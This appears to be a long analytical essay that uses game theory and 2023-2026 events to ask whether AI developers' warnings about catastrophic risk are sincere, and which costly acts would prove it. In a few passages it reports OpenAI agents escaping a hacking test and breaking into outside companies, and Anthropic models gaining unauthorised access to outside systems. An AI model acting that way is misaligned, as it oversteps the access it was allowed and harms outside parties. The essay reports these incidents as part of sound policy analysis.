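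Even proof that executives exaggerate the danger would not show that AI is safe. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that whether a warning is profitable has no bearing on whether it is true, and that people should judge the danger by studying the technology.

### The belief that someone else will build it anyway

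Coxon says researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The idea goes back to the beginning of OpenAI. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that in that case somebody other than Google had better get there first. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection released during a lawsuit between the two men.

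This can be an honest reason, but the worse a developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more certain it must be that its own work makes almost no difference to the risk. If losing is as bad as winning is good, joining a race benefits a developer only if it adds less risk than (1 − p1)W/D. Suppose the existing risk, p1, is 25%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the developer may add up to 8.3 percentage points. If it is a thousand times as bad, the limit is 0.075 points.

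An individual engineer can easily be certain that the work would continue without him, because his employer would replace him. It is harder for the head of a leading company to be certain of this, because the company's new models set the pace for everyone else. Acting on this belief can also help make it true. OpenAI's founders entered the race because they thought Google would run it without them, and later developers could then cite OpenAI as well as Google as a reason to join.

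The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story, told in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), is a warning from the earlier race to build the atomic bomb. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

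Coxon noticed something similar at Anthropic, describing "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that China is the real reason for building, because people did not give that reason when OpenAI began. They add that anyone who thought both racing and losing would be horrible should at least have raised the possibility of a treaty. This objection, made in 2025, is somewhat weaker now that leading developers have called for a joint slowdown.

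### Beliefs that people do not feel

A person may sincerely state a belief without acting as though it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they expect to happen to them. They suspect that some AI executives accept the arguments that AI is dangerous but have never imagined their own friends dead. They quote a 2015 remark, which Lovely attributes to Altman, that AI would probably destroy humanity, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The economist Bryan Caplan calls this a missing mood, because someone who expected the world to end would show some grief or horror.

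Developers may also have become so used to the risk that they fear it less. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, whereas AI researchers casually exchange estimates of doom above 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares note that anaesthetists tolerated a death rate of 1 to 10 per 10,000 patients for more than two decades before simple monitoring standards cut it about a hundredfold. The anaesthetists had studied the deaths extensively but had come to regard them as unavoidable.

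Self-selection could have the same effect without anyone changing their mind. Some people in 2015 expected alignment to be very hard, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, none of them founded OpenAI. The people who did had found some reason to think that things would turn out well.

This is plausible but very hard to test, because almost any behaviour would fit it. Yudkowsky and Soares call parts of it guesswork. A calm executive might not feel his belief, or might have lived with it for ten years, and a frightened one might be sincere or acting.

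The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the developers believe what they say, and that this is the problem. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, written the day after Coxon resigned, he attributes their conduct to a "technological salvation ideology", a phrase he takes from the writer Adam Becker. He argues, without giving figures, that AI companies could stop developing their most dangerous agents at almost no cost to their projected revenue, so money cannot be the main motive.

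Newport's second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, has better evidence. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Newport argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He admits that OpenAI may also have wanted a good test result before selling shares, but says conversations with people connected to the companies have persuaded him that ideology matters more.

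Newport also thinks superintelligence is many innovations away. One of his readers replied that the best AI models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Newport's account of the developers' motives does not depend on who is right about this. If that account is right, building is evidence that the developers are sincere.

### Large gains and small private losses

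Someone might fear AI and still think building it is worth the risk. Goedecke reports that many believers think humanity can survive in the long term only with the help of superintelligent AI. For them, a permanent pause eventually ends in humanity's defeat, so its value is below zero. If W is 10 and a pause is worth −5, a developer that states a 10% risk can justify racing alone as long as D/W is below 14. If a pause were worth zero, the limit would be 9.

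Others think human extinction would be no great loss. Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent it as "speciesist", because he regards superintelligent machines as the next step in evolution. For him D is small, so racing stays within the bound at almost any risk.

A longer life could matter even more. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. Suppose a founder cares only about his own lifespan and has 40 years left without superintelligence, 1,000 if it goes well, and none if it goes badly. He should prefer building it to never building it as long as the risk of it going badly is below 96%.

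But this does not make him want to hurry. Suppose the risk is 25% now, and he has a 5% chance of dying in the next five years. Building now gives him an expected 750 years. If a five-year pause would cut the risk to 15%, waiting gives him about 807 years. Waiting is better as long as it brings the risk below roughly 21%. A founder who wants to live forever has good reason to accept a pause that makes AI safer, unless he is old or ill.

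Such a person can lose nothing more than his own life, so it is no worse for him if everyone else dies too. The states in Tan's model likewise count only their own losses. The prize can also distort the choice, because part of what the winner gains may come from the loser. Suppose a firm would gain 10 by winning, 8 of it taken from its rival, and each would lose 90 in a catastrophe. Considering only itself, the firm would race at any risk of catastrophe below 10%. Together, the two firms would gain only 2 and lose 180, so the race is worthwhile for them only below about 1.1%, even before counting losses to anyone else.

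Musk came close to describing a private calculation of this kind in 2025, when he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Money seems a weaker explanation for OpenAI's early staff. In 2016, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, the founding team's salary was $275,000 plus some shares, while one researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. But AI companies now offer their staff far more.

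### The safest builder

LeCun also attributed Amodei's conduct to a "huge superiority complex". A more charitable reading is that a developer may believe that someone will build AGI and that everyone will be safer if that developer builds it first. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Musk, and adds it to his model of two states.

As before, V is the value of safe AGI, I is what the leader spends, and the follower gets no share of the prize. This time the probability of catastrophe depends on who leads. It is p_own if the state deploys its own AGI and p_rival if its rival does. Leading is worth (1 − p_own)V − p_own·D − I, and following is worth −p_rival·D. The difference is

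(1 − p_own)V − I + D(p_rival − p_own)

When the two risks are equal, D disappears, which is Tan's cancellation effect. When the state thinks its own AGI is safer, the last term is positive. This saviour premium is the size of the loss multiplied by the difference in safety, so it grows with the state's dread of a catastrophe.

The table shows how valuable AGI must be before the state prefers leading to following, when I is 4 and the state's own risk is 20%.

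| How much riskier the rival's AGI seems | Value needed, D = 90 | Value needed, D = 900 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 5 | 5 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 percentage points | 2.8 | none |
| 5 percentage points | none | none |

"None" means that the state would race even if AGI were worthless, just to stop its rival from deploying it. With D at 900, a difference in safety of less than half a percentage point is enough to make it do so. People who fear a catastrophe most can therefore have the strongest motive to race.

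This holds when the state fears a larger loss, but not always when it thinks a loss is more likely. If it raises its estimates of both risks by 20 percentage points, the premium stays the same but the prize is less certain, so racing becomes less attractive.

The premium also exists only if the rival is going to build. With V at 10, as in the earlier example, leading is worse than a joint pause, and the gap widens as D rises. A developer that races because it trusts nobody else should therefore be especially eager for a pause that covers everyone. It has reason to share its safety research too, because a safer rival shrinks the premium.

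The weakness is that two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. The emails also show that a developer can distrust a rival for reasons other than safety in this sense. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he feared its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This fear of a rival's success lowers L, but it is not evidence that he thought DeepMind's AI was more likely to kill everyone.

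### Why one optimist is enough

A race can begin even if every developer is unselfish and honest. Bostrom and colleagues describe how this can happen in what they call the unilateralist's curse. Everyone in a group wants what is best for all, and any member can take an action that affects all the others. Each member takes the action if they independently judge that it would do more good than harm, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

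In the model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the action's true value is −1, it should not happen, but one person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

The curse also makes agreements harder to reach. If a pause needs the consent of five companies and would really be worth 1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will misjudge it and refuse. Once one company is building, the more worried ones have a reason to build too, in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

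The saviour premium differs from the curse, although Tan presents it as a formal version of the same idea. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the premium arises only because a developer thinks its own AGI would be better than another's. The two can reinforce each other, because among several companies that compare their own safety with their rivals', the one that sees the largest advantage for itself is the most likely to have overestimated it.

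Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, vote, or require a higher estimate before acting. If the true values of possible actions also follow a bell curve centred on zero, with the same spread as the errors, each of two people should act only when his estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only when it is above 1. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at Asilomar the following February.

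The principle would have condemned some actions that many people admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. A later forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends the dissenters. But the record of past dissenters is a poor guide to building superintelligence, because the world survived their mistakes.

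### Honest, consistent and justified

People who accuse a developer of hypocrisy often confuse the questions of whether it is honest, consistent and justified. A developer is honest if it states its private estimate of the risk. It is consistent if its conduct follows from that estimate, its values and what it expects its rivals to do. Whether it is justified also depends on what everyone else stands to lose and whether its estimate is sound.

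A founder who builds at a 25% risk because he hopes to live for a thousand years may be honest and consistent, but he is also risking other people's lives. A company that privately puts the risk at 1% but says 10% to win favourable rules is dishonest, though its decision to build may be consistent. An engineer who thinks his employer's work is fatal for everyone, and that his own part in it matters, is inconsistent if he wants to live but stays, even if he talks about it frankly.

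Pressure from rivals can make racing consistent with a belief that AI is dangerous, and may partly excuse it, but it does not excuse a developer that refuses a joint pause it could trust. Being honest about the danger also does not give anyone permission to impose it on others. Part of Coxon's complaint was that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the principle of conformity has the same problem. If only those able to take an action vote on it, two out of three may approve something that almost all of the millions of people it affects would reject.

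## What the developers have said and done since 2023

The sentence on extinction that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in May 2023 called the risk a global priority but did not call on any company to do anything about it. A developer that privately thought the danger remote could have signed it without giving anything up. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Musk signed that letter, as Grech (2026) recalls in *Dario Is Right*, and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months.

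Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. If so, he had little reason to want even a joint pause, and the game he saw in 2023 was closer to deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

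Few company heads have given a numerical estimate of the danger. Musk has estimated the risk of extinction at as high as 20%, and Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, both figures are well above the 10% at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. At 25%, with L at −10, a developer should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its rival will pause too. However, Amodei's figure includes disasters short of extinction, so a smaller D may be appropriate for it.

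### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its precautions to what its models could do. The company promised to temporarily stop training more powerful models if they outpaced "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted by PC Gamer. The promise did not depend on what rivals did.

Among the simple games, pausing is the best reply to a racing rival only in chicken and harmony. But Anthropic also hoped to change how its rivals behaved. In a post explaining the later change of policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this aim a "race to the top" and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

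Anthropic withdrew the promise on February 24, 2026. A month earlier, Amodei had warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The company gave several reasons. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial did not settle how dangerous they were, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And no single company could take some of the precautions that the old policy would eventually have required. RAND had described its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

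Competition also played a part. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls this a collective action problem, because if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible developers could no longer do useful safety research. Pausing alone is the worst outcome in this account, so it fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The account also contains Tan's saviour premium, since Anthropic counts itself among the responsible developers.

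The new policy replaces the old promise with several that depend on what rivals do. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
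| Every rival with such a model can argue strongly that it is safe | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak precautions | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic's conditional promises match the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would not want to keep such promises, but it could still publish them if, like Anthropic, it judged for itself whether the conditions held. Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to judge this.

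An insincere developer might well have kept the 2023 promise as good advertising until it had to stop training. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet reached that point, and giving up the promise somewhat damaged its reputation. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. But Anthropic also thought it likely enough that a rival would press ahead without strong safeguards, and a company that expects to break a promise has a reason to withdraw it first. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic believes its warnings, but better evidence about how far others can rely on a voluntary promise, since this one lasted 29 months.

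### A call for a pause and a petition

On June 4, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, Axios reported. It disclosed at the same time that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, made the call in a post. They wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow development down or halt it for a while, according to Quartz (2026).

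PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* points out that Anthropic would slow down only if other leading developers did so in a way that outsiders could verify. The slowdown would have to include developers in several countries, which the Council on Foreign Relations considered an extremely complex form of arms control. *What's Happening Now* quotes a passage saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that the world needed.

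This is close to Tan's view of restraint, which is only partly right in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader that waits also holds the frontier still for a while. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a similar proposal in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard thought this would stop the frontier from moving, which is wrong, since a rival could use the model to build a better one. But the leader would have given up its advantage, and Howard complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite. He wanted Anthropic to act on its own argument and was not asking for a slowdown himself.

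Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call for a joint pause was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Early that June, Anthropic had also filed a draft for a public share sale, and it soon released a new model, Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. A sincere developer would ask for a joint pause while building quickly if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a stag hunt with rivals it distrusted. But an insincere developer could have made the same call, because the conditions were so demanding that Anthropic was unlikely to have to pause soon.

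The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but its signers don't promise to slow down themselves. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies.

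John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the petition because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may become necessary. That knowledge could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the tools the petition requests would matter more. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing those tools without waiting for the government.

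A company could endorse the petition without committing itself to anything, so its endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity. The individual signatures are slightly better evidence. More than a thousand employees signed, and it is hard to believe that they were all helping with a marketing campaign. A company that later refused a workable slowdown would also have to explain itself to many of its own staff.

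### OpenAI's August pause

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described what the company had stopped:

- Immediately after the incident, it paused the use of its most advanced models on research computers in any run that could execute code or reach the internet. It then restarted these runs one by one under tighter controls.
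- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models that it meant to release.
- It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and gave no date for starting it.
- Many experiments with Astra, its next model, remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

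One reason was the break-in, and the other was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. OpenAI said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Both OpenAI and Anthropic partly blamed reinforcement learning for their security incidents, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI had paused the kind of training it held partly responsible.

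Anthropic, by contrast, had said in a 186-page report four days before OpenAI's announcement that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after somebody accidentally gave them an internet connection.

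A developer that pauses while its main rival declines to might be playing chicken or harmony. But the races in those games end in a shared catastrophe, and OpenAI also faced the more ordinary danger that another break-in would hurt it whatever Anthropic did. An airline similarly has reason to ground a faulty aircraft even if its competitors keep flying.

An insincere developer could have paused too. OpenAI was expected to sell shares to the public, and several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety organisation Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI took the risk of hacking seriously, but weak evidence about how seriously it took the risk of extinction.

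Outsiders also had no good way to measure what OpenAI gave up. It moved most of the computing power it took from the Astra class to its other models, and it released Astra less than a month after the announcement. It may have given up more by putting its largest run on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads its alignment work, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November was longer than OpenAI's two-week pause, but only someone who knew Anthropic's plans could say how much progress the company lost.

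### September's agreement

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence". Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and added, in the same message, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

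Some people took Hubinger's message for marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, but admitting that a company doesn't know how to control its future models gives investors a reason to hesitate. In the same week, Paul Christiano, who thinks people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Coxon had decided to leave because of similar fears.

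In an essay published on September 12, Amodei wrote that developers must slow down. In January, thezvi had read an earlier essay of his as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. He feared that such a swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

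He proposed three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same continuous access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and said that some forms of the second would need government support because of legal obstacles. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

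Other developers replied quickly. According to Grech, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Hassabis said that the "direction is correct" but that the details needed refining.

In a two-player stag hunt at a 25% risk, each of the four men would have needed only to believe that his rival was more than one-third likely to pause. With three rivals, any one of whom could keep the race going, he would have needed to believe that each was about 70% likely to pause. So a developer could take its rivals' public agreement fairly seriously and still not trust it enough to pause. Governments made trust harder. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the United States could not pause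 "because the Chinese won't pause", and President Trump called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy".

Musk and Hassabis gave up nothing by agreeing with Amodei. Amodei and Altman promised to admit evaluators, which could be a greater sacrifice if they keep their promises, because a developer that planned to cheat would not want inspectors in the building. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was sceptical of OpenAI's record, pointing to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A sincere company may prefer to choose its own inspectors rather than accept those a state would send, but an insincere one would prefer this too.

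Amodei's plan also suits a company that is ahead. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning commercially and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would be worth most to the leader. That gives an insincere leader a reason to propose one, but it makes the offer more believable too, since a leader that gains from an agreement has less reason to break it.

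### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Most of the public dispute in 2026 was between OpenAI and Anthropic, and other companies' words are harder to compare with their actions. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that AI's abilities must not get ahead of its safeguards and that Amodei's idea was worth considering, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Two DeepMind researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, criticised Astra because its reasoning was harder to follow than earlier models'. They thought that competition might weaken companies' motive to fix this and that regulation could help.

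Hassabis seemed less keen on regulation. In October he expected AGI within two or three years, having long said it was at least five to ten years away. But he told the Wall Street Journal that it was a mistake to regulate something people did not yet understand, and that bad rules would do more harm than no rules, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Earlier in the year, Semafor had reported his concern that no company could slow down by itself without some action by regulators. Both views may be right, but then the main option left is a voluntary agreement between companies, which antitrust law makes difficult. His statements fit a sincere developer in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but they also fit one that would prefer no slowdown.

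Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI scientist and director of alignment signed the July petition, as did employees of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Their signatures do not bind their companies. Musk has given a high estimate of the risk, signed the 2023 call for a pause and endorsed Amodei's proposal for pacing, but his three-word reply did not commit SpaceXAI, as his AI business is now called, to anything.

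Le360's list of the signers' employers includes no Chinese company, though the list is incomplete. Much of the American case for racing depends on what Chinese developers would do if the United States slowed down. Bessent's remark shows what an American official expects Chinese developers to do, but it isn't evidence of what they prefer.

### What continued

The companies kept releasing models between their warnings. In the same week that Pachocki wrote that developers could not responsibly keep up their top speed for much longer, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" and that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. By early December, Google, Meta and Anthropic had followed Astra with Gemini 4, Muse Wonder and Claude Fable 5.2.

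A developer can consistently call for pacing and still release models, since Amodei's version of pacing allows both training and progress. Releasing models would contradict a claim that any further building is fatal, but none of these companies has claimed that. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sincere and insincere developers would have released their models.

Spending may matter more, because it affects what the companies will be able to do later. In its securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company could still slow its research under these contracts, because it can use the computers to serve customers or to study safety. A complete halt would be much harder, because the company would still owe the money but have less to sell.

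Such contracts can change the game without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose that a developer would lose 5 in unused computing power during a joint pause, making the pause worth −5 instead of 0. With W at 10 and D at 90, racing alone is then better than a joint pause at any risk below 15%, instead of 10%. A developer that puts the risk at 12% would keep a joint pause before signing the contracts but want to break it afterwards. The same applies to OpenAI's purchases of computing power, though an insincere developer would sign such contracts too.

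### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

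The signers do not agree about AI. Nate Soares wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, belongs to a movement that wants faster progress. Other signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Several signers run AI companies and may gain if customers trust Anthropic less. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement that Amodei signed, joined them. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a gap between the company's "safety" branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI.

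Anthropic is accused of warning about a race while taking part in it. The charge is true, and applies equally to OpenAI, but it does not show that the warnings are insincere, because a sincere developer in a prisoner's dilemma would do both. The statement concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company.

The charge about weakened pledges is better evidence, although "quietly" does not describe the change of February 2026, which Anthropic announced and defended at length. The word fits some earlier changes better. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to design the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.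 Anthropic listed both changes and its reasons in the policy's public revision history, but few people outside the field read such histories.

Amodei had answered part of the criticism in his September essay. He wrote that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building too fast would be reckless, and that Anthropic had looked for a middle way. He also wrote that the company had argued for regulation even when critics accused it of seeking rules that favoured it. This is a coherent defence of racing against rivals who will not stop, but it does not explain why investors should regard a company as safe when the head of its alignment research says it has no plan for the system it is trying to build.

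## Actions that would separate sincere developers from insincere ones

An insincere developer could have done most of what the leading AI companies did between 2023 and 2026, such as signing the petition, praising Amodei's essay and putting off a training run for a few weeks. Economists have long studied how job applicants and governments can prove that they mean what they say. Their usual answer is that the speaker must do something an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying.

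### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much a listener can learn from cheap talk, meaning statements the speaker can make without giving anything up. The speaker knows something the listener does not, and the listener then makes a choice that affects both. If they want the same thing, the speaker has no reason to lie. As their interests diverge, the listener can rely only on increasingly vague messages, and beyond a certain point learns nothing.

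Talk can fail even between developers who would both keep a joint pause. In the stag hunt with a 20% risk, a developer that intends to race gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival races, so it too would promise to pause, in the hope that its rival does. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. The promise has some value, because a developer that has convinced its rival does best to keep its word, but making it doesn't show what the developer intends.

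Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an action can convince people when words alone would not. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people need less effort than others to earn a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only able people find it worth the effort, so it is evidence of ability even if it taught them nothing.

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to governments and distinguished sinking costs from tying hands. A government sinks costs when it spends money it won't get back whatever happens, for instance by moving troops. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer only if it breaks its word, for instance because voters would punish it for backing down. A developer sinks costs by holding back a finished model, and ties its hands by signing a contract to pay a penalty if it exceeds an agreed speed.

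### The price of a convincing signal

An act separates sincere developers from insincere ones if only a sincere developer would gain more by convincing its rival than it would lose by the act. Suppose a developer publicly puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, with W, L and D as before. Its rival believes the risk is 20% and will pause only if it is confident that the developer will pause too.

A sincere developer that convinces its rival gains 18, because a joint pause, worth 0, replaces a joint race, worth −18. A developer that privately puts the risk at 5% would use the rival's pause to race alone, which would raise its payoff from −4.5 to 5, a gain of 9.5. Only the sincere developer would therefore give up 12 to convince the rival. Both would give up 5, so doing that would not show which developer is sincere, and neither would give up 20.

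The smallest convincing sacrifice is nearly the whole value of winning, which is 10, so a delay of a few weeks is far too small unless those weeks decide the race.

Tying hands is cheaper. Suppose the developer signs a contract to pay 6 if it breaks the joint pause. The sincere developer never pays, because it does not want to break the pause. The developer that privately believes the risk is 5% would also sign, because it prefers a joint pause to a joint race. It would then keep the pause, because racing alone would be worth 5 − 6 = −1. The contract does not show what either developer believes, but the rival no longer needs to know, because both would keep the pause.

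A developer that prefers the race would refuse. For the firm described earlier, with L = −2 and a 2% risk, racing together is worth about 2.1, pausing together 0, and racing alone 2 after the penalty. Tied hands are therefore a better test of whether a developer is sincere about its preferences, while a sunk cost is better for testing sincerity about beliefs. As with any penalty, this one works only if someone is still able to collect it.

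### What each act would reveal

The same act can mean different things in different games, so the table assumes that an observer knows which game the developer says it is in.

| Act | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Fatal game (pausing dominant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of danger | Almost nothing | Little, since a developer planning to race would warn too | Little, since it may hope to scare a rival into pausing alone | Doubt about its sincerity if it keeps building |
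| Spending on safety | Concern about accidents | Concern about accidents | Concern, or readiness to give way | Little, if no spending can make AI safe |
| Pausing alone | Motives beyond its own payoff | Hope that the rival will follow | Expectation that the rival will race | Belief in its own warnings |
| Promising to stop if named rivals stop | A wish for an agreement that it would be tempted to break | An intention that it has reason to keep | Possibly a threat to race if they do | Doubt about its warnings, since it needs no condition |
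| Admitting inspectors | That it is not racing in secret | That it is keeping a pause, which may be enough | Resolve as easily as restraint | That it has really stopped |
| Backing binding law | Willingness to give up the chance to cheat | Distrust of its rivals | Little, if the law mainly restrains the rival | A wish to stop others, though it could stop itself today |
| Accepting liability | Confidence in its own AI | Confidence in its own AI | Confidence in its own AI | Nothing, if nobody would survive to collect |
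| Sharing the prize | That profit is not its main motive | That profit is not its main motive | The same, and it makes giving way easier for the rival | Nothing, since it expects no prize |

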